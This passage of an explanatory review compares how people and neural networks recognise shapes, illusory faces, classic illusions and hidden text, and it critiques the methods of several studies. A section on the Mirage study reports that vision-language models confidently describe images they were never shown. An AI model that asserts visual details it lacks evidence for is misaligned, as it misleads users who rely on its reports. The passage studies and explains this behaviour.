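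Other kinds of damage mattered less. Removing colour lowered the networks' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on average and people's by 1.9. At 1% of normal contrast, VGG-16 still got 17.5% of images right, while people were at chance. People seem to have the largest advantage over networks when the damage hides fine detail but leaves the larger shapes visible.

In a 2018 extension, the same group trained networks on distorted photographs. These networks did better than people on the distortion they had trained on, but the benefit hardly carried over to other distortions. For example, training on noise that turns random pixels black or white didn't help with noise that shifts the brightness of every pixel. Some training schemes may do better. Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) report in *Better Models Through Worse Images* that training on degraded images helps align CNNs with people, who cope well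 with both noise and blur.

In 2019 the group proposed a reason for the networks' fragility. They made images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When an answer matched either cue, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50 about 22% of the time. This preference for texture would explain much of the noise result, because noise disrupts the texture of every patch but leaves large outlines intact. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) suggests that texture and local statistics are perhaps the easiest features for a network to learn, so training does little to make it learn others.

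By 2021 the gap between networks and people had partly closed. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 comparison of 52 networks in which those trained on the most data made the most human-like errors, while those trained on less data made more idiosyncratic ones.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

To decide whether errors are human-like, researchers need to know which images they fall on. In 2020 Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed measuring this with error consistency:

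κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, then

κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

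With 100 images, each observer makes 20 errors. Accuracy is 80% for both observers in every row of this table, but κ ranges from −0.25 to 1:

| Errors in common | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 8 | 76% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that CNNs agreed well with one another in which images they classified correctly, and so did people. Agreement between CNNs and people was little better than chance. A network can therefore match human accuracy while misclassifying quite different images.

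The measure doesn't depend on which wrong answer an observer gives, so if a person calls a dog a wolf and a network calls it a bottle, they count as agreeing. It is also unstable when errors are rare. If two observers are each 98% accurate on 100 images, they make two errors each. With no errors in common κ is −0.02, and with one in common it is 0.49, so a single photograph can make two observers seem similar rather than unrelated. Lonnqvist and colleagues point out that measures based on individual errors can need hundreds of trials per condition. They made their task harder and compared plain accuracy instead.

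### The right parts in the wrong arrangement

Even a high κ doesn't reveal why two observers err on the same images. To find out what information an observer uses, researchers can remove one kind and keep the rest. Baker and Elder did this for configural shape in 2022, with silhouettes that keep their local features but lose their overall arrangement. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for testing networks on psychological experiments, describes their design. The silhouettes came from nine ImageNet categories, with 40 examples of each, and appeared in three versions:

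- Whole silhouettes, unaltered.
- Fragmented silhouettes, in which the object's two halves became separate pieces next to each other.
- "Frankenstein" silhouettes, in which the top and bottom halves faced opposite ways but still joined into one object.

A Frankenstein bear might have a head that points left and feet that point right. Most of its outline still curves as it did in the original, so an observer who checks only for bear-like ears and paws will find them.

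People did much worse on both altered versions. The networks did about as well on the Frankenstein silhouettes as on the whole ones, and attempts to train them to use the overall shape failed. Here the lower human score is evidence that people make fuller use of shape, because the altered figure is a poor likeness of a bear. The macaque face cells that Sharma and colleagues recorded were similarly tolerant of shuffled parts.

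In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) note that the test has limits. Mirroring half of a symmetrical object, such as a bottle, does not change its shape. Black silhouettes can also hide subtle differences in arrangement that would be clear in a full picture.

### Why shape bias was the wrong target

Researchers had hoped to make networks more human-like by raising their shape bias, the share of shape answers among answers that match either the shape or the texture. But because this measure is relative, a network can raise its score just by getting worse at recognising textures. Suppose a network labels 100 images whose shape and texture conflict, and names the shape in 20, the texture in 5 and something else in 75. Its shape bias is 20/25, or 80%. Another network that names the shape in 60 and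 the texture in 40 has a shape bias of only 60%, although it recognised three times as many shapes.

Doshi and colleagues replaced the ratio with a test that a network can pass only by using the arrangement of an image's parts. They made visual anagrams, pairs of images built from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. An image generator produced both pictures at once, adjusting the pieces until each arrangement looked right.

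A network gets a point only if it labels both images correctly. A network that only tallied the pieces would give both images the same label, so it could be right about half of the individual images and still score zero. Random guessing among the nine categories would score 1/81, or 1.2%.

| Network | What it learned from | Both images correct |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 77.78% |
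| DINOv2-B/14 | Unlabelled images | 61.11% |
| ViT-B/16 | Images with category labels | 23.61% |
| ResNet-50 | Images with category labels | 16.67% |
| BagNet-33 | Images with category labels, in small patches | 5.5% |

The best of the 86 networks approached human scores. The highest scorers were all vision transformers, which are networks built on self-attention. But self-attention isn't enough to produce a high score. SigLIP and ViT-B/16 both use it and classify ordinary ImageNet photographs almost equally well (74.96% and 76.35%), yet SigLIP scores more than three times as high as ViT-B/16 on anagrams.

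The models differ in training data as well as training method, since SigLIP and DINOv2 learned from far more images than ImageNet contains. The test also seems small. Every score in the table matches a multiple of 1/72 after rounding, which would fit a test of 72 pairs, one for each ordered combination of two different categories. If so, SigLIP solved 39 more pairs than ViT-B/16, a large difference, but ViT-B/16 solved only five more than ResNet-50.

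BagNet scored barely above chance, which rules out the possibility that a network recognises the wolf just from the new edges created where the rearranged pieces meet. BagNet can use local detail like these edges, but not information about how distant parts relate.

Three methods that raise shape bias improved anagram scores little or not at all: training on photographs with altered textures, silencing all but the most active units in each layer, and adversarial training. The result for adversarial training shows a limit to what robust networks have in common with people. Adversarial perturbations made for these networks alter features that people notice, such as the shape of a frog's head, but a network can depend on recognisable parts like a head without depending on how they fit together.

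### How some networks process wholes

In a vision transformer, information can pass between distant patches at every layer. Doshi and colleagues blocked some of these connections in DINOv2 to test their effect on its anagram score. When each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, the score fell sharply, most of all in the middle layers. When each patch could draw only on more distant patches, the score barely changed. ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches, which is consistent with its low anagram score.

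They also compared how similar the network's activity was for different pairs of images. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another high scorer trained with captions, two images made of the same pieces produced more similar activity than two different pictures of a wolf. This began to change just past the middle of the network, and by the last layers sharing pieces no longer affected the similarity. In ResNet-50, images made of the same pieces still produced the most similar activity in the last layers.

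A 2026 follow-up, Doshi, Fel and colleagues' *When Models See Wholes*, separates information about each patch's position from information about its content. In networks with high scores, the position information stays intact into the deeper layers, while the content information changes in response to distant patches. For example, a curved grey tube could be a trunk or a tail, and only the rest of the animal shows which it is. Removing this influence of context in the middle layers made the anagram score collapse, so the networks need it for the task.

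An illusory face poses the same problem, because a hole in an electrical socket looks like an eye only in the right surroundings. The anagrams contain no faces, so it is not yet known whether networks that do well on them also respond to illusory faces as people do.

### Image generators as classifiers

Networks that generate images had already produced striking results on shape bias. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024) used text-to-image generators as classifiers. Many such generators learn to remove noise from an image, guided by a caption. To classify a photograph, the researchers added noise to it and had the generator remove the noise once for each candidate caption, such as one naming a bear and one naming a bicycle. They then chose the caption that gave the smallest error.

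Google's generator Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, slightly higher than people's. The generators also came close to human accuracy on distorted images, and their errors were more like people's than those of earlier networks. On a few well-known illusions, their reconstructions matched what people see. In the ambiguous rabbit-duck drawing, they made each animal face the correct way, and they placed a face where people see one in a rock.

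The 99% figure is the same relative measure that Doshi and colleagues criticise, so it doesn't show that Imagen recognises 99% of shapes. Part of the figure may come from the noise used to train generators. When Jaini, Clark and Geirhos trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with similar noise, its shape bias also rose steeply. The rabbit-duck drawing is widely reproduced online, so a generator could have learned both readings from captions.

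Some independent evidence suggests that generators represent arrangement. The one that painted the anagrams had to make the same 16 pieces look like a wolf in one order and an elephant in another, which it could not have done from texture alone. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) offer a broader explanation in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. An ordinary classifier can rely on only the easiest cue that predicts the label, while a generative one has to model the whole image. In their tests, generative classifiers relied less on misleading cues. They are slower, however, because the generator has to run separately for each possible answer.

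### Joining up a broken outline

Arrangement also matters when most of an object's outline is missing. People group nearby fragments that line up into a continuous edge, an ability called contour integration. Lonnqvist and colleagues, at the Swiss institute EPFL, tested it in 50 people and 1,038 networks with pictures of everyday objects in 12 categories. They replaced each object's outline with separate elements and varied their number from 12% to 100% of the maximum. Half the participants saw short line segments that followed the outline, and the other half saw round dots with no direction. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds.

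The researchers tested some networks by translating their ImageNet labels directly into the 12 categories. They also trained new output layers on 120 other fragmented pictures for each condition. The table gives average accuracies calculated from curves fitted to the results. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 8%.

| Elements shown | People | Networks, original labels | Networks, new output layer |
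|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

On complete outlines and colour photographs, people and most networks did nearly perfectly. With fragments, the networks' original labels were almost useless. A new output layer helped a great deal, so the networks' inner layers held information about the fragmented objects that their original output did not use. Lonnqvist and colleagues describe the networks as barely above chance at the 35% level even with the new layer, but their curve shows accuracy at about four times chance. People and networks differed more clearly in how much additional fragments helped them. Between the sparsest and fullest pictures, people gained about 62 percentage points, while networks with a new output layer gained about 19.

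The amount of training data predicted much of the variation between networks (correlation 0.814). The amount of computation per image predicted less (0.334), and the type of architecture mattered little. A few networks trained on around five billion images approached human performance. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, was nearly indistinguishable from people without extra training, and several generations of such models have been released since.

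Lonnqvist and colleagues attribute these differences to contour integration, which they measure as accuracy with line segments minus accuracy with dots. People and networks both did better with segments, but people gained more. Networks that gained more from segments were more accurate overall, and the gain tended to grow with the amount of training data (a correlation of 0.594).

However, a line segment contains more information than a dot even if nobody joins it to its neighbours, because it gives the direction of the edge at that spot. A network could use many such directions separately, as a kind of texture. Segments turned in random directions would be a useful control, since they have the same local features but no longer line up.

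The researchers also trained small networks on fragmented pictures. These developed a stronger shape bias than an earlier network trained specifically for shape, but became slightly worse at colour photographs. Doshi (2025) likewise found that standard CNNs lack human-like contour integration but can learn it with further training. So a CNN's architecture doesn't prevent it from joining contours, but it apparently has little need to when it is trained on ordinary photographs with category labels. Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that one reason is that people tend to photograph objects from a clear view, whereas in everyday life objects are often partly hidden behind others.

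A later summary of the experiment, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, is more pessimistic. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) report there that every network fell far below people on the fragmented images, and that contour integration seemed unrelated to a network's general ability to recognise objects. The summary doesn't mention GPT-4o. The full paper's results are more mixed, since the typical network fails badly but the ones with the most training data get fairly close to human performance.

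According to both versions, networks can recognise colour photographs almost perfectly without joining contours well. Herzog and colleagues wonder whether this is partly true of people too, and whether recognising contours and recognising objects are separate processes. If they are, a network could miss the broken outline of a pan and still recognise real pans much as people do.

### Silhouettes and two hundred networks

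A study led by Biyu He at New York University, published in *iScience* in September 2026, found a similar gap with unbroken outlines. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), first author Mugihiko Kato and He altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks of many designs. Some pictures became plain black silhouettes. Others kept only a texture, such as fur with no visible outline. In others, many small copies of an object filled the frame, which kept the object's inner details but destroyed the overall outline.

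No network reproduced the human pattern across all of these conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Spektrum reports that networks sometimes mistook altered images for crossword puzzles, which is a strange error by human standards. ImageNet has a category for these puzzles, and a frame packed with small objects does look rather like a grid, so this may be another case of a classifier assigning the least bad label on its list.

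Given the range of networks, this result is unlikely to come from one poor design. The result is compatible with the high anagram scores of SigLIP and DINOv2, because matching people on one test is much easier than matching them on every condition. Silhouettes also lack the colour, shading and inner detail that anagrams have. A network might relate parts to one another well but fail when the parts are missing.

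Besides outlines, shading and the contours inside an object also convey its shape and help people recognise it, particularly from an unusual angle. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) compares people and networks on shape cues including these, based on 120,000 images of objects with substituted textures. As its title indicates, people and networks still differed.

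### Is the match with the brain a match in texture?

Texture may explain why networks predict human brain responses as well as they do, even if networks and people use shape so differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG) while 57 people viewed 200 photographs and two altered versions of each. One version had the background removed. The other kept only the texture, which a program made by rebuilding the photograph's local patterns without any recognisable object.

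The researchers then used five networks to predict the brain responses. The networks' activity for the original photographs predicted people's responses to those photographs only marginally better than their activity for the textures did. The networks' predictions were best when people looked at textures. A network can evidently match this kind of brain recording quite well without representing the object.

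*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) draws the same conclusion more broadly. It starts from the observation that networks that get better at recognising objects do not reliably get better at predicting neural responses, as they should if both measured the same underlying ability.

These results make a network's correlation with brain activity weaker evidence that it sees the way people do. They don't show that the brain ignores shape, since people's recognition drops sharply when the arrangement changes. The brain could represent texture strongly in many places and arrangement in fewer, and EEG, which blends the activity of large areas, would then mostly pick up the texture. Similar texture in the pictures could also explain some of the weak match that Gupta and Dobs found between networks and brain responses to illusory faces.

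### When only the motion survives

All of these tests use still images, but people usually see objects move. *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (Kar, 2026) compared people, neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex (a region important for recognising objects) and a range of image and video networks. When videos disrupted what objects looked like but preserved how they moved, people and the macaque neurons remained robust, but most networks trained to recognise things in videos generalised poorly.

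Predictive world models, which learn by predicting how a scene will develop, handled the changed appearance much better and matched the macaque neurons most closely. Like SigLIP, DINOv2 and the image generators, they learn from a task that can't be solved using an object's category alone, which may be why all of them have to represent more than the easiest cue. But none of the networks reproduced the change over time that Kar found in the macaque cortex, where early responses depended mostly on appearance and later ones followed the motion whatever the object looked like.

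## Do vision-language models see illusory faces, or just say that they do?

Some vision-language models label about half of illusory faces "human", but the label often depends little on the face. Several models label scrambled copies of the faces "human" at least as often, and one gives that label to every blank patch of colour. A change of wording can create or remove a model's preference for the face. Researchers have done much less testing of current large models on illusory faces. Tests with other illusions suggest these models use the image but also rely on what they have learned about famous illusions.

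### Taking the face away

A model's rate of "human" answers doesn't reveal what in the picture produced them. Chen and colleagues therefore gave each model the illusory face and three controls from the same photograph:

- **Background:** a square crop that overlaps none of the faces the annotator marked.
- **Scrambled copy:** the face region cut into an 8-by-8 grid, with its 64 tiles shuffled.
- **Colour patch:** the face region filled with its average colour.

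Pareidolic selectivity is the share of faces that a model calls human minus the share of one kind of control that it calls human. If the model responds to the face, this difference should be positive for all three kinds of control.

The main test used 400 photographs from Faces in Things whose illusory faces had looked non-human to the annotator. For each photograph, the models could choose a human, animal, cartoon or alien face, or "other", which was described as none of the above. The table shows how often each model chose "human".

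| Model | Illusory face | Background | Scrambled copy | Colour patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| ViT-B/16 (no language) | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column, but of the two, only LLaVA-1.5 chose "human" less often when the face was gone. SmolVLM, another small generative model, was the only other model to choose "human" more often for the face than for every control. RetinaFace detected a face in only one of the 400 face regions and one of the backgrounds.

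In signal detection terms, LLaVA-1.5 and SmolVLM seem to differ mainly in their criterion, or how readily they answer "human". For telling intact faces from scrambled copies, LLaVA-1.5's rates give a d′ of about 0.9 and SmolVLM's about 1.1, though SmolVLM's figure is very rough because it called only one scrambled copy human. SmolVLM's low rate of "human" answers doesn't mean it is less sensitive to the face. It called 93% of real faces human, so it can evidently use the label when a person is there.

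Scrambling a region into 64 tiles changes the arrangement of its parts, but will often cut through an "eye" as well. LLaVA-1.5's responses may therefore depend on whole eyes rather than on eyes above a mouth. The shuffled quarters that Sharma and colleagues showed to people and macaques would separate these explanations better, because they left most parts whole.

### People in blank patches

Qwen2-VL's answers are the clearest case of a model reporting a face without visual evidence. Chen and colleagues also asked the three generative models to describe 20 of the colour patches in a few words, with no list of categories. LLaVA-1.5 typically described a wall and SmolVLM a solid colour. Qwen2-VL described a person in all 20, usually someone standing in a room with a white wall and a window. So the forced choice between five labels can't be the only reason it answered "human".

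When given the same instructions with no image, Qwen2-VL still chose "human", even when that option came last in the list, and it produced the same description of a person in a room. A blank patch apparently has the same effect on this model as no image, and the answer comes from the text.

Much larger models also describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about images in 20 fields, without the images. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions like those evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

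Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six standard tests of visual understanding when the images were removed. The questions therefore contain many clues to their answers, and a high score is weak evidence that a model used the picture. GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess, so the prompt's wording affected its answers here too.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains that the usual training method allows this behaviour because training pictures are never missing or mismatched, so models are never penalised for answering without a picture. The model in effect fills in the image most likely to accompany the question. A photograph of a person is a reasonable guess for a question about kinds of face, which would explain Qwen2-VL's answer about a person in a room. *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that such answers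 leave a recoverable trace in a model's internal activity, which might help software flag them.

However, Asadi and colleagues tested models without any image, and a blank patch is still an image. Their results therefore don't show that GPT-5 would report a person in a grey square.

### How the wording changes the answer

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the same images with different descriptions of the categories, giving the generative models three versions. The first listed only the five category names. The second, used for the results above, described four of the categories as kinds of face. The third added that the crop "may contain a face-like pattern" and widened "human" to include human-like face patterns.

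| Model and wording | Illusory face | Background | Scrambled copy | Colour patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, names only | 11% | 17% | 6% | 12% |
| LLaVA-1.5, kinds of face | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, hint and wider category | 96% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, one text per category | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, four texts per category | 36% | 30% | 22% | 0% |

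LLaVA-1.5 preferred the faces to all three controls under only one of the three wordings. A wider definition of "human" could justify applying the label to more of the illusory faces, but not to a plain patch of colour. The hint seems to have raised the rate of "human" answers so far that the image no longer mattered. An experimenter who looked only at the illusory faces would have mistaken the rise from 59% to 96% for stronger pareidolia.

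Qwen2-VL's rate for illusory faces also rose across the three wordings, from 9% to 51% and then 81%. Its rate for colour patches went from 0% to 100% as soon as the instructions mentioned faces. SmolVLM's rate for illusory faces stayed between 4% and 6%.

CLIP's pattern reversed for a different reason. CLIP turns the image and each category's text into lists of numbers and picks the text whose list points in the most similar direction. As in other classifiers, "human" only has to score higher than the alternatives. Suppose a scrambled toaster scores 0.21 for "a human face" and 0.19 for "none of the above", so CLIP picks "human". If a description of textures replaces "none of the above" and scores 0.24, the result becomes "other", although the image and its score for "human" haven't changed.

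The four-text version made this kind of change, describing "other" with phrases such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face" and averaging the four texts for each category. Across all 4,536 regions in the collection, when the text for "other" was "none of the above", CLIP ViT-B/32 assigned only 0.5% of scrambled copies to that category. With the four texts, it assigned 62% of the scrambled copies and 98% of the colour patches to "other".

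Chen and colleagues suggest that face-like fragments in the scrambled copies might contribute to CLIP's "human" labels, in line with other networks' reliance on texture. Their further controls make fragments an unlikely main cause. With one text per category, the two CLIP models also labelled 84% to 98% of heavily blurred and phase-scrambled copies "human". Phase scrambling keeps the strength of every wave pattern in an image but shifts their positions, so few recognisable fragments should survive. A simpler explanation for all of these results is that the models had no good alternative label.

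The four-text version doesn't fully fix the problem either. It also added phrases such as "two eyes and a mouth forming a face" to the description of "human", so some of the rise from 19% to 36% may have occurred because that description now fits illusory faces. CLIP ViT-B/32 still classified 30% of backgrounds as human. CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 58% of phase-scrambled copies as human, compared with 36% of the intact faces.

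### Does "a face" mean "a human face"?

People judge separately whether something looks like a face and whose face it is. Chen and colleagues propose that vision-language models merge the two judgements. The models learn the word "face" from captioned images, where a face usually belongs to a person. A model that detects a face in a teapot would then label it human by default.

LLaVA-1.5 fits this account well. When the categories were described as kinds of face, it answered "human" for 45% of the faces that the annotator had read as animals, but for none of the colour patches. Its "human" answers seem to depend partly on something face-like in the image, and they often differ from the annotator's reading of the same face.

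The account doesn't explain the other high rates. Qwen2-VL can't have registered a face in a blank patch or a missing image. Both CLIP models chose "human" most often for images in which scrambling had destroyed the face, at least when each category had only one text.

CLIP's text encoder provides some direct support. In both versions, the phrase "a face" is closer to "a human face" than to any other category's text. The margin is larger in ViT-L/14, which also labelled more illusory faces as human than ViT-B/32 did. But ViT-L/14 labelled more backgrounds and colour patches as human too, so its higher rate may not come from how it represents faces.

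Chen and colleagues also note that ViT, which learned without language, rarely chose "human". But they classified its answers by comparing each image with illusory faces that the annotator had already labelled. The other models had no such examples, so ViT had an advantage. SmolVLM did learn from images and text, yet it put most illusory faces under "other", so training on captions can't be enough to make a model call every face human.

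The experiment has other limits. The generative models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small enough to run on a laptop. The free descriptions covered only colour patches and scrambled copies, so they don't show whether any model would mention a face in an intact teapot without being asked to choose a category.

### Larger models and a few faces

There is little evidence about larger models and faces. In *Faces from Fragments*, Krútilová compared 20 people with CLIP, two CNN face detectors and Google's Gemini on Mooney faces, which are faces reduced to patches of black and white. The study used new images because any published set may have been in a model's training data. The test had 13 faces, each shown upright and upside down, and eight objects.

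| | Upright faces | Inverted faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.4% | 73.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini, asked "face or no face" | 100% | 100% | 25.0% |
| Gemini, asked for a description | 100% | 76.9% | 12.5% |
| CLIP | 100% | 38.5% | 0% |
| Face detectors | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini reported more faces when the question mentioned them, as the smaller models did. When asked only for a description, it came close to the human rates. But it falsely reported faces in two objects with one question and one object with the other, so this difference could easily be chance. Mooney faces also depict real or imagined people, so seeing a face in one is correct. The results show Gemini can recognise a badly degraded face, which is a different ability from pareidolia.

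In an informal test on a personal blog, altunenes gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a handful of images containing illusory faces and asked for the three most prominent objects in each. The model did not report the face in a tangle of server cables or the one in a well-known photograph of a church, but it reported both in blurred versions of the images. Blurring removes the details that identify cables and windows, so a face may become the best remaining description. The question also makes the omissions hard to interpret, because a person who clearly sees the face in the church might still list a door, a window and a roof.

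When Gemini labelled the blurred version of the church "Face (Pareidolia)", it might have seen a face-like pattern or matched the picture to web pages that discuss it. Researchers can test this better with geometric illusions, because they can change the true answer while keeping the figure recognisable.

### Illusions that aren't

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles of the same size look different because small circles surround one and large circles surround the other. A model could have learned from its training text that the correct answer is "the same". In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tested models on figures that resemble famous illusions but aren't illusions, such as circles that actually differ in size. Many of the models treated these ordinary pictures as illusions.

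*Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) added a human comparison and asked separately how each figure looks and how it really is. On genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the images, Claude 3.5 for 61% and people for 62.5%. On fake versions of the illusions each model had got right, GPT-4o answered both correctly for 14% and Claude 3.5 for none, while people got them all right. The models usually answered that the two parts looked different but were really the same, which is the textbook answer to the genuine illusion.

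A model can also fail for reasons other than reciting that answer. When the researchers removed the surrounding shapes that cause the illusion, Claude 3.5 still answered both questions correctly for only 12% of the images. These images no longer contained a famous figure to recognise, so the model may have been poor at seeing real differences between simple shapes. GPT-4o improved to 52%, which fits the idea that recognising the illusion had misled it.

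Sun, Li and colleagues ran a larger test on 15 models in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026). They altered classic illusions so the correct answer changed, and made matching controls without the misleading context. They asked two opposite questions about each picture, such as whether the parts were the same and whether they were different, and gave credit only when the model answered both correctly.

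| Model | Classic illusion | Altered illusion | Control for classic | Control for altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87 points when the illusion changed, about twice the 44-point fall on the controls. Sun and colleagues conclude that memory overrides what GPT-5 sees, and the comparison with the controls supports this. But GPT-5 also missed about half of the differences when there was no illusion, so memory can't account for all of its errors.

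They interpret Claude Haiku 4.5's more even scores as a sign that it relies on the current image. But Haiku may see little more than GPT-5 does and just answer "different" more often, which could produce much of the same pattern. A model that answered "same" to every picture would score 100% on the classic illusions and 0% on the altered ones, averaging 50%. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both average 48%.

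The same problem affects another of their results. On illusions of size, instructing GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its accuracy on altered figures by 64 points but lowered it on the originals by 84. GPT-5 seems to have switched from nearly always answering "same" to usually answering "different". If the instruction had made it look more closely, both scores should have stayed high or risen.

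Changing the picture helps more than changing the instruction alone. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.5% accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 on original and altered illusions. For most kinds of illusion, the researchers first used software to remove the misleading context or add reference lines, and they told the model what to look for. The model could use visual differences once the software had made them obvious, but the score doesn't measure how well it sees the unedited figures.

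### What it looks like and what it is

People can know that two lines are equal and still see one as longer. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested whether current models' answers show the same split between knowing and seeing. The study collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 about 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Some drawings reversed the misleading context, which should make the other line or circle look larger, and others removed the context.

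Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked which line was actually longer. When the question was which line looked longer, it gave that answer nearly 90% of the time, even after being told that the lines were equal. With extended reasoning on, 85% of the answers that picked a side picked the one that looks larger to people. A fixed preference for "top" or "left" would give 50%, because the reversed drawings swap the sides.

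Sonnet must therefore have used the drawing to find out which way the context pointed, but it could have done this without seeing one line as longer. A model that has read that a circle looks bigger among small circles could find the small circles and apply the rule. Watanabe acknowledges that the data can't show which explanation is right.

Sonnet also detected real differences of 10% almost perfectly, much better than the older models did. But these differences appeared only in drawings without the misleading context. The experiment didn't include fake illusions like those that GPT-4o and GPT-5 failed, so it doesn't show whether newer models still fail on them.

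The Kanizsa triangle is closer to pareidolia than the other figures because it makes people see an object that nobody drew. Three discs with wedges cut out seem to lie under the corners of a white triangle. When the wedges faced outwards, so that people no longer see a triangle, the models still reported one 90% to 100% of the time. Sonnet reported a triangle more often for these controls than for the real illusion, much as CLIP detected more "humans" in scrambled faces than in intact ones.

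Watanabe left out faces because they have no single correct answer, but the same two questions would work for them. Researchers could ask a model separately whether the teapot in an image looks like a face and whether the image shows a real person, with scrambled copies and blank patches as controls. A human-like observer would answer "yes" and "no" for the intact teapot, and "no" to both for a blank patch. Using newly found objects would make it harder for a model to answer from memory.

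## Why do vision-language models miss text that people read by squinting?

Vision-language models usually miss words formed by the broad light and dark areas of an image, although people can often read them by squinting or stepping back. Fine detail seems to be the main obstacle. Shrinking or blurring the image removes much of it and helps many models, but studies disagree widely on how much this helps. In one model studied closely, the internal activity clearly reflects the presence of text but only weakly reflects which characters it contains.

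### How a picture can hide a word

A street scene can contain a hidden word if everything inside the letters is slightly brighter than everything outside them. Close up, the word is hard to see because the windows, signs and shadows differ in brightness far more than the letters differ from their surroundings.

Suppose the letters are 10 grey levels brighter than their surroundings on average, while the fine detail varies with a standard deviation of 40. Shrinking the image to an eighth of its width and height replaces each block of 64 pixels with roughly their average. If the detail varies independently from pixel to pixel, averaging divides its standard deviation by √64, or 8, reducing it from 40 to 5. The letters are still 10 levels brighter than their surroundings, so their contrast rises from a quarter of the standard deviation to twice it. The benefit is smaller in real images, where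 neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object, such as a window, and so don't vary independently. Too much shrinking also merges the letters' strokes with the background.

Squinting blurs fine detail in a similar way, and stepping back makes it too small for the eye to resolve.

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on images made with a special font, which draws one phrase in thin outlines and another in soft shading in the same place. In one image, the outlines read "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading reads "HAPPY HUMAN". Ten people and six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, transcribed 300 of these images at two sizes. Only exact transcriptions counted as correct.

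| Image size | Phrase | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 pixels | Outlines | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| 512 × 512 pixels | Shading | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Outlines | 0% | 0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Shading | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

The models can evidently read the shaded letters once the outlines are gone. Telling them about both phrases and asking them to attend to the shading as if the image were blurred barely helped. With these instructions, Gemini 3.6 Flash usually reported two phrases but read the shading correctly in only 0.7% of the large images. The models' extra phrase was usually unrelated to the real one, so the instructions mainly produced false positives. Similarly, a hint about faces made LLaVA-1.5 report "humans" in patches of plain colour.

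The human scores for the large images may be slightly too high. The same people apparently saw each image at both sizes, and the small version could have revealed the shaded phrase.

### Does shrinking the image solve the problem?

Li, Cai and Wang (2025) reported in *SemVink* that it nearly does. Their test, HC-Bench, has 112 images, half with a hidden word and half with a hidden object. They made the images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and ControlNet, an add-on that makes the generator match a black-and-white picture of the word or object while it follows a description of a scene. A strength setting controls how closely the image matches that picture. Below 1.2, people could not perceive the hidden content.

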